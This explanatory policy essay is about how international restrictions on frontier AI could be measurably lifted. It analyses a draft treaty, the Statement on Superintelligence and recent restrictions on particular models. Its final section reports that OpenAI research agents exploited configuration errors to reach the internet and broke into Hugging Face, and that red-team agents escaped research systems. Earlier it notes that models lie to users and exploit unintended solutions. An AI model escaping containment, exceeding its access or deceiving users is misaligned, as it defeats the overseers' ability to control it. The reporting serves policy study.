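# Measurable conditions for lifting restrictions on frontier AI development

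## What would be restricted, and why the ending matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and politicians want governments to halt or cap the development of more capable ones because they fear such systems could escape human control or give whoever holds them enormous destructive power. Most of these people describe the limits as temporary, but they give far less detail about what would end them. A lift condition is a stated event or finding that loosens or ends a restriction, such as a date, a safety finding, or proof that inspections work. If nobody can measure whether the condition has been met, governments will have to bargain over whether it has, with a great deal of money and military advantage at stake.

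In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty that shows what the restrictions could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. The team calls the exact numbers in the draft guesses in need of further study.

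### Training compute, algorithms and alignment

Developers train a frontier model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or three trillion trillion. Frontier development needs thousands of specialized chips, which are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second.

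Models also improve because researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. The same number of FLOP therefore yields more capability each year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these algorithmic gains, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability.

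Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns alignment, meaning whether an AI system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. A model's behavior comes from training rather than hand-written rules, and researchers can't yet read most of it from the weights. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. They infer that developers will not have solved alignment by the time superintelligence is within reach, though they don't claim to have fully defended this. They discuss the objection that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. They reply that early systems might not be capable enough, and that people might have no good grounds for trusting them with the work. This disagreement affects plans for ending the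 restrictions, because someone who expects automated research to work will plan for a short pause, while Scher and colleagues plan for one that could last decades.

### Caps on compute, bans on research, bans on capability

A compute cap is an upper limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. A research ban forbids work on methods that would make models more capable or cheaper to train. A capability ban forbids building a system with a specified ability, whatever the method. The draft treaty contains all three.

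Its capability ban is the broadest and the hardest to apply. Members may not develop superintelligence by any means, and the legal definition covers any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that, and no one can confidently predict before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they fall back on compute because developers can estimate it in advance. The coalition would also treat any unauthorized development that breaks the numerical limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

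| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Any other training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
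| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared sites only, open to inspectors |

The chip rule makes the compute cap harder to break. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would take them about a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years at full speed, or about four at the 50 percent utilization that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Anyone who wanted to break the cap in a reasonable time would need a larger cluster, which would have to be located where inspectors can reach it. Members would have 120 days to list and gather their larger clusters.

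Developers have already trained models above the cap. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one of that size unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception for something it judged safe, such as medical technology.

A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the threefold yearly trend continued, a run at the cap would after one year match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. After four years it would match a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the main argument for restricting research as well. The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research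 on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

Enforcement looks much weaker for research than for chips. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI. To enforce limits on research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and money and asylum for whistleblowers.

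The technical body may change the thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so those two governments would control any loosening. Scher and colleagues intend the arrangement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they leave the exact conditions for ending it open.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

No international agreement limited frontier AI development as of late November 2026, though the United States and China had begun talking to each other.

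The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. The term is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to the systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

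Analysts writing in War on the Rocks (2026) classed these steps as confidence-building measures, which, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. The steps do not restrict development, and they include no enforcement and no way for one party to verify that another is keeping to an agreement.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. Neither government has publicly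 explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers only how armies use AI, so it would leave developers free to make their models as capable as they like.

Trump also announced on November 20 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. These could in principle limit development, but nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would happen or how the rules would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Another summit was expected in Miami in December. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

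### Who has a stake in the ending

A restriction could be lifted prematurely, while the danger it addresses remains, or kept needlessly after the danger has passed. People disagree about which mistake is worse, partly because they hold different beliefs about AI and would start from different positions.

Those who fear lifting restrictions too early think that mistake is much worse than lifting them too late. If a misaligned superintelligence takes control, the mistake can't be undone, whereas a restriction that lasts too long can still be lifted. Scher and colleagues argue on these grounds for preparing a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They also list drawbacks of waiting, including the loss of beneficial AI and the burden on industry. And they grant that leaders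 may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. So delay can add to the danger as well as reduce it, and how much it adds depends on how well inspections work.

Incumbents are the countries and companies that lead in frontier AI when restrictions begin, and latecomers are the rest. Latecomers have reason to fear that a temporary freeze will leave them permanently behind. Existing large models would stay in use, nobody could train new ones to match them, and the incumbents would decide when that changed. Current chip policy partly supports this fear. Trump said in November that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China, WGCU reported. The same week, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries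 objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The complaint only partly fits China, which trails the United States in chips but would hold a veto under the draft treaty. Other countries could make it more forcefully. They would have no veto over the thresholds unless the United States and China admitted them to the governing council, and those that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to the AI chips it controls.

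Incumbents may gain from a delay in lifting restrictions if the restrictions hold back their rivals. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government with that aim could find reasons to call any evidence of safety insufficient. It's less clear that a compute cap would preserve the American lead. Scher and colleagues count the loss of that lead among the costs of their own proposal, presumably because others could catch up to the cap while American laboratories could not go beyond it. Anyone can also download the weights of many of the largest existing models, which reduces the advantage of having trained one before the cap.

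Developers who want to resume have the clearest interest in how the restrictions end. They have paid for chips and data centers expecting to train larger models, and they employ people whose work the research ban would forbid. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They cite a center founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs as a model for finding these staff other work. Developers also have the models and expertise that any safety finding would draw on. If the condition for lifting restrictions relied on developers' own evidence, they would have much of the control over a decision they profit from.

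### Relaxation, termination, expiry and withdrawal

A restriction can be loosened (relaxation) or ended (termination). Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would be relaxation, as would exempting one class of models. Dissolving the coalition and all its limits would be termination. The argument is over what should justify a decision to do either.

A restriction with a sunset clause ends on a set date or event unless the parties renew it. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The draft AI treaty includes a sunset for emergency changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Without a sunset, a restriction stays in place until the parties act to lift it, so a single veto can keep it in place indefinitely.

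When one state withdraws from an agreement, the others remain bound by it. A state can do similar damage without leaving, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Some treaties survive such losses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still has 191 parties, even though North Korea left it and acquired nuclear weapons.

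An AI treaty would probably be more fragile. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if only the United States and China paused, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If either country withdrew, the remaining members would have little to gain from keeping their limits, and the restrictions could collapse whether or not the conditions for lifting them had been met.

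## The parts of a measurable condition

Governments that want restrictions to end for a good reason, and not because a member has withdrawn, must state that reason in a form they can check. Such a condition has five parts. The indicator is the quantity to be observed, and the threshold is the value it must reach. The condition also names who measures the indicator and what evidence they may accept. The last part is the legal effect, meaning whether reaching the threshold loosens the restriction automatically or only permits governments to decide whether to loosen it.

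Investors already write conditions like this. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017) reports that venture capitalists may take control of a startup's board if its earnings before interest and taxes fall below a level set in the contract. Earnings are the indicator, an accountant can measure them from the company's books, and control changes hands without further bargaining. These contracts also suggest an option between lifting a restriction automatically and merely permitting it to be lifted, which is to change who decides. In an AI treaty, reaching a threshold could suspend any single country's veto, so that a majority could raise the compute cap.

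### Accuracy and verifiability

A condition is accurate if it tracks how dangerous AI is, and verifiable if rivals can agree on whether it holds. A calendar date is easy to verify, but it arrives regardless of how dangerous AI is. The condition "no future system will escape human control" would be highly accurate but impossible to confirm.

Economists who study contracts distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can prove to a third party, such as a court. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* explains that people often can't write complete contracts because they can't describe some events and verify them to a third party. In Hart's example, a power plant built next to a coal mine needs pure coal, but the contract can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Both managers can see the ash,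 but the mine may be within its rights to keep delivering ashy coal. Because bringing in coal from elsewhere would be expensive, the mine can then charge the plant a high price for cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

Something similar could happen with a lift condition. American and Chinese scientists might both conclude privately that a new training method is safe. If the treaty has no agreed way to prove this, either government could deny that the method is safe and demand a concession, perhaps on chip exports, in return for its consent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let both governments do this, since each has a veto over the thresholds.

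Hart has had to revise the theory behind this example. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two other Nobel laureates, criticized its foundations, and Hart accepted that they were right, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*. Part of their argument was that parties who both know a fact can sometimes write a contract that penalizes lying about it. But someone has to enforce the penalty, and no court can reliably enforce one against the United States or China.

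An inaccurate condition can lead governments to lift a restriction too early (premature lifting) or keep it too long (needless retention). If rivals can't verify the condition, the likely error depends on what happens when they disagree about whether it has been met. The draft treaty keeps the limits in place by default, so a dispute tends to lead to needless retention, whereas under a sunset clause it tends to lead to premature lifting. A stricter threshold makes premature lifting less likely but needless retention more likely, so the parties need a better indicator to reduce both.

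### The Statement on Superintelligence, word by word

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a short Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people have since signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that work on superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

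The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so the conditions are necessary for lifting it but not sufficient. A government could accept that both hold and still keep the ban.

"Broad" could describe the share of scientists who agree, or the range of disciplines and countries they come from. "Scientific" leaves open whether the developers' own employees count, who know the systems best and have the most to gain from resuming. "Consensus" could mean near unanimity or a large majority, and the signatories name no one to declare that it exists.

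"Will be done" requires a forecast of how developers will behave. Experts could agree that a safe method exists and still expect a company in a hurry to skip it. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, drops this requirement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, where the consensus need only be that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably". A laboratory demonstration might be enough for that. "Safely" and "controllably" are also separate requirements. A system that harmed nobody, but that its operators could not switch off, would be safe without being controllable.

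"Strong public buy-in" is harder still to define, since the signatories don't say which country's public counts or how much support is strong. The institute released an American poll alongside the Statement, in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. That figure measures support for waiting, and people who want to wait may still oppose building the system later. Accounts of the poll's wording also differ. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum copy of the text, describes the 64 percent as wanting to wait "until it is proven". Proof is a much stricter standard than agreement, and perhaps an impossible one. The blogger thezvi signed the Statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence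 safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The texts differ even on what should be banned. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the context paragraph that thezvi reproduces with the Statement uses "essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban based on Hardin's definition would cover less capable systems and probably take effect years earlier.

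### The list in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting restrictions. The list is in their explanation of the treaty rather than its articles, so it would not be binding. They write that the conditions "may include" these four, and that leaders may want to add progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

The first condition on the list is a strong alignment research field with a "years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". "Years-long" is the closest the list comes to a number, and two years would satisfy it. Researchers choose which problems to work on, so a field could build a good record on easy ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build.

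They also want "an established consensus about the efficacy" of methods for aligning superintelligence. They clearly mean a consensus that the methods work, but the wording would also cover a consensus that they fail. The next condition is "strong misuse and proliferation controls", which could refer to written rules or to their results. The last is a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". Anyone could verify that governments had created such a project, but whether it was cautious enough is a matter of judgment.

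The vagueness is striking because Scher and colleagues prefer numbers elsewhere. They note that treaties often contain numerical caps, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, because numbers prevent disputes over qualitative language. Their draft also specifies when an attack must end. Members may sabotage or bomb a forbidden AI project as a last resort, but must stop once the coalition certifies that the project has ceased or its owners verifiably surrender or destroy their chips. No article of the draft contains a comparable test for lifting the restrictions.

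The draft treaty does include some of the missing parts. Its technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new thresholds. This provides a body to do the measuring, one source of evidence and a legal effect, which is that the findings would permit a change but not require one. All members would also meet every three years to review how the treaty was working. The draft still lacks an indicator of safety and a threshold for it.

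### Turning consensus into a test

"Broad scientific consensus" can be turned into a measurable test, though doing so has drawbacks. Suppose governments wanted to use expert opinion to decide whether to raise the compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The numbers in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Part | In the Statement | A measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Scientific consensus | Share of experts who answer yes to: "Is there less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that training at 10^25 FLOP under treaty inspection causes a million deaths within ten years?" |
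| Threshold | "Broad" | 80 percent, in two surveys a year apart |
| Who measures | Nobody named | An office appointed jointly by the United States and China, which surveys 100 experts drawn by lot from a published register |
| Evidence | Unspecified | Secret ballots, after every expert has received the same test results |
| Legal effect | No lifting before consensus | The cap rises unless both governments object within 60 days |

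Governments could now agree on whether the experts had said yes, and they could calculate how often sampling error would produce the wrong result. If 75 percent of a large register would answer yes, a random sample of 100 would reach 80 percent about 15 percent of the time, and two independent samples would both reach it about 2 percent of the time. The second survey therefore makes governments less likely to lift restrictions too early, but more likely to keep them needlessly. If 85 percent of the register would answer yes, one survey would fall short about 7 percent of the time, and at least one of two would fall short about 13 percent of the time.

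These are errors in measuring opinion, and the experts could also be wrong about AI. Because a vote doesn't count their reasons, the cap would rise if 85 percent answered yes, even if the rest had a repeatable experiment in which the safety method failed. Developers and governments would dispute who belonged on the register. Experts who knew what their answers would trigger might vote for the outcome they wanted. The question could also go out of date, for instance if researchers found a way to build dangerous systems far below the cap.

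In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an expert council that would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects governments to resist being bound by its estimate. They might care more about unemployment than the council did, or be more or less cautious about the same danger. Finke also proposes surveying American and Chinese experts now, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

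### Finke's grades

Finke's paper is a rare attempt to compare lift conditions systematically. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute cap, and grades seven types of condition on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty, and precedent in earlier treaties. Finke wants accuracy to hold up even when companies try to satisfy the condition without reducing the risk, or when somebody tries to keep the restrictions in place. Preservation of sovereignty means that a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.

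| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lift condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
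| Conditions left for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic benefits from developing AI safely. Governments that feared AI less would care more about the other three criteria.

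Several grades look too generous. The absence of AI incidents gets a high grade for verifiability because courts and insurers already know how to measure damage. Yet Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer, and that somebody who wanted the restrictions to continue could stage one. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. With that many incidents, the condition could not require that there be none at all. Governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count and who had caused it, which makes verifiability medium at best.

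Medium accuracy is also hard to defend for the same condition. Finke calls a lack of incidents weak evidence and doubts it would show that unrestricted development is safe. The restrictions would prevent some incidents, so a year without any could mean that the restrictions were working and should stay.

The creation of a global AI project is highly verifiable because governments can announce and inspect it, but that verifiability does not extend to the "due caution" that Scher and colleagues also want. Finke rates the precedent for a treaty with no lift condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

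Preparedness has the only high grade for accuracy, but that grade depends on someone finding the right test. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that required only the first result would have lifted its restrictions based on a test that the system soon failed.

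Finke's ranking also treats verifiability as something governments can trade for accuracy. But when nobody can verify a condition, whichever government holds the veto decides whether it has been met, so the accuracy of the condition depends on that government's judgment and motives. In the end, Finke recommends that a new organization propose the conditions after the agreement has begun, and doesn't grade how accurate those future conditions would be.

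### The case for vague wording

There are good reasons to leave a condition vague. People can agree on a principle before they agree on its details. The Statement's signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Many of them would probably not have signed if the condition had specified a survey question and a required percentage. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor".

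A vague condition can also be harder to game. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) summarizes work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for high test scores, they may neglect creativity, which is harder to measure. Developers who had to pass one safety test would likewise have reason to focus on it and neglect dangers it didn't cover.

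*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to weigh these advantages. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act, while courts decide the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when they apply it afterward. Most of the work of a rule is done once, when lawmakers decide what it should be, but drivers and courts have to interpret a standard each time it comes up. Rules therefore save more work when they apply often. A standard seems better suited to a compute cap, because governments would raise the cap only a few times and working out the right safety test today would take a great deal of work, if it is possible at all. A standard could also cover discoveries that nobody foresaw, just as a duty to deliver "pure" coal might cover ash.

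The argument is weaker without a court. Kaplow's standards work because a judge eventually decides what they mean, but the United States and China would interpret "broad scientific consensus" for themselves. Either could stall by demanding more evidence. Developers would also struggle to plan. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, told the Statement's supporters that he would have stayed silent if they had asked for a permanent ban. He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how research would proceed. Ball also replied to Tegmark that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement.

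A precise condition can also be complex. Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule can have many parts and exceptions. A treaty could require several safety tests and keep some of them secret until the day of testing, which would make it harder for developers to prepare for one test alone. Governments could also keep the threshold vague and be precise about the rest of the condition. Nobody yet knows which experiment would show that a superintelligence is safe, but negotiators could already settle who will judge the evidence, how much access the judges will have to developers' models, and what happens to the cap if they can't agree.

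## How restrictions on AI systems have been lifted so far

There has not yet been an international limit on frontier AI to lift, but authorities and companies have restricted particular AI systems and later lifted the restrictions. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models for 18 days, and that September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

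These cases are much smaller in scale than a treaty. Each restriction lasted weeks, and none required rival governments to agree. Italy and the United States restricted who could use finished models, and only OpenAI restricted training. Because all three restrictions ended, they can't show how often a restriction would fail to be lifted. They do show what people accept as proof when they have to decide quickly.

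### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's grounds: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about them, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

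At first the Garante set only a general condition, that ChatGPT comply with privacy rules, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on April 5, and the company asked it to lift the order. On April 11 the Garante made nine demands, listed in full in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the order from the day OpenAI met the first seven. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's own reports, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarizes them.

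| Demand | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain publicly how it trains on personal data | April 30 | Published a notice |
| 2. Let people object to the use of their data | April 30 | Added a form |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | April 30 | Accepted requests, but was still studying how to make corrections |
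| 4. Show users the notice before they register | April 30 | Added links |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | April 30 | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users keep their own data out of training | April 30 | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Exclude minors, going by the age they declare | April 30 | Excluded children under 13, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared parental consent |
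| 8. Verify ages properly | Plan by May 31, in use from September 30 | Listed five methods in May and chose an outside firm on September 29 |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | May 15 | Ran a newspaper interview and notices without prior agreement |

This was mostly a process condition, which a company meets by completing a procedure, whatever risk remains. Anyone could check most of the seven items by visiting OpenAI's website, but the items measured the dangers less well. For example, a twelve-year-old could get past the age gate by entering a false date of birth. The Garante had also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, but it asked for a way to complain about the errors and set no limit on their number.

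OpenAI told the Garante in a letter on April 28 that it had met the seven demands, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day. The Garante's public statement relied on that letter, ANSA (2023) reported. An OpenAI spokesperson made the weaker claim that the company had "addressed or clarified" the issues, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

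OpenAI's answers to two of the seven demands were open to dispute. The company had not worked out how to correct false information. It also let teenagers use ChatGPT, although the Garante's press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), had said that users must declare themselves over 18. The Garante could reasonably overlook this, since its eighth demand would eventually allow minors with a parent's consent. Even a detailed list left room for interpretation, and the Garante interpreted it generously. A government with a veto over a treaty and a reason to delay could have cited either problem to refuse to lift the restrictions.

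The Garante had less success with the demands that fell due after ChatGPT returned. In May 2023 it complained that OpenAI had launched the information campaign without consulting it. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly over the campaign and the lack of age checks. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because responsibility for the case had passed to Ireland's data protection authority in February 2024, when that authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The judgment rested almost entirely on this procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), so it did not settle whether OpenAI had done what the Garante wanted. Anyone who lifts a restriction in return for later compliance needs to be sure they will still have the power to enforce it.

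### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in a private letter on June 12, 2026. Anthropic would need US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use them, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 for the general public that passes certain questions, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to a different model. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

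The department published no condition for lifting the control. Ghaffary and Eastland report that White House officials wanted reassurance that Anthropic could limit jailbreaks, but this set no threshold. Anthropic could probably never have prevented all jailbreaks, and if the officials would accept some, nobody outside the talks knew how many or how serious.

On June 26 the government let a selected group of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly around 100, resume using Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though Anthropic had designed it to be the safer of the two for public use. So the first relaxation depended on who the users were, which is easy to verify, and did not require officials to decide how safe either model was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking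 the customers".

The department withdrew the rest of the control on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. His letter said Anthropic had promised to proactively detect and address the models' security risks, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and report any malicious activity. The wording of the first promise is uncertain, because Ghaffary and Eastland quote Lutnick as writing "deter" where other outlets have "detect". The letter is private, so outsiders can't tell whether the company promised to deter attackers or to detect risks.

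All three promises concern future conduct, so nobody could have tested on June 30 whether Anthropic had kept them. The company also announced more specific measures, according to MeriTalk. It would add classifiers to identify and block harmful cybersecurity requests, and would give the government access to new models before release. It had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Officials could have used such a scale to set a threshold for lifting the control, but the companies had only started to develop it when the control ended.

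Anthropic's promise to cooperate on standards and releases also covered future models, which the June 12 control did not. This looks a lot like hold-up, since the government could ask for more before ending the control. Anthropic may have been willing to cooperate anyway, but it had filed for a stock market listing on June 1 and had good reason to settle quickly. It was also unclear whether the department could legally use export controls to regulate access to AI models, so both sides may have preferred a deal to a court case.

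### OpenAI's training pause, 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The indicator for resuming was therefore OpenAI's own confidence, with no stated threshold, and OpenAI could change its mind at any time.

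Reports differ on the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, while the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, gives September 20. The later date fits better with OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune, that it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date may be a typo for September 20. If September 2 is correct, OpenAI kept training for 18 days after the incident.

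During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, barred its frontier training from the internet, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training. It announced this about three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

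The test results could support either resuming or waiting. OpenAI's systems were presumably safer once it had fixed the flaws, but finding several unknown flaws is also a reason to suspect more. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would notice. A measurable condition could have been that a new team of agents tries to escape for two weeks after the last repair and fails, which would have taken longer than the whole pause.

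There is also some evidence about how reliable OpenAI's confidence is. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It used the pause to harden and attack its own research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also held back its largest planned run to gather "more evidence of alignment". The September incident happened within weeks, so the repairs had probably missed something. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which counts in favor of its monitoring. But the company had a strong incentive to feel confident because, as it wrote in August, meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

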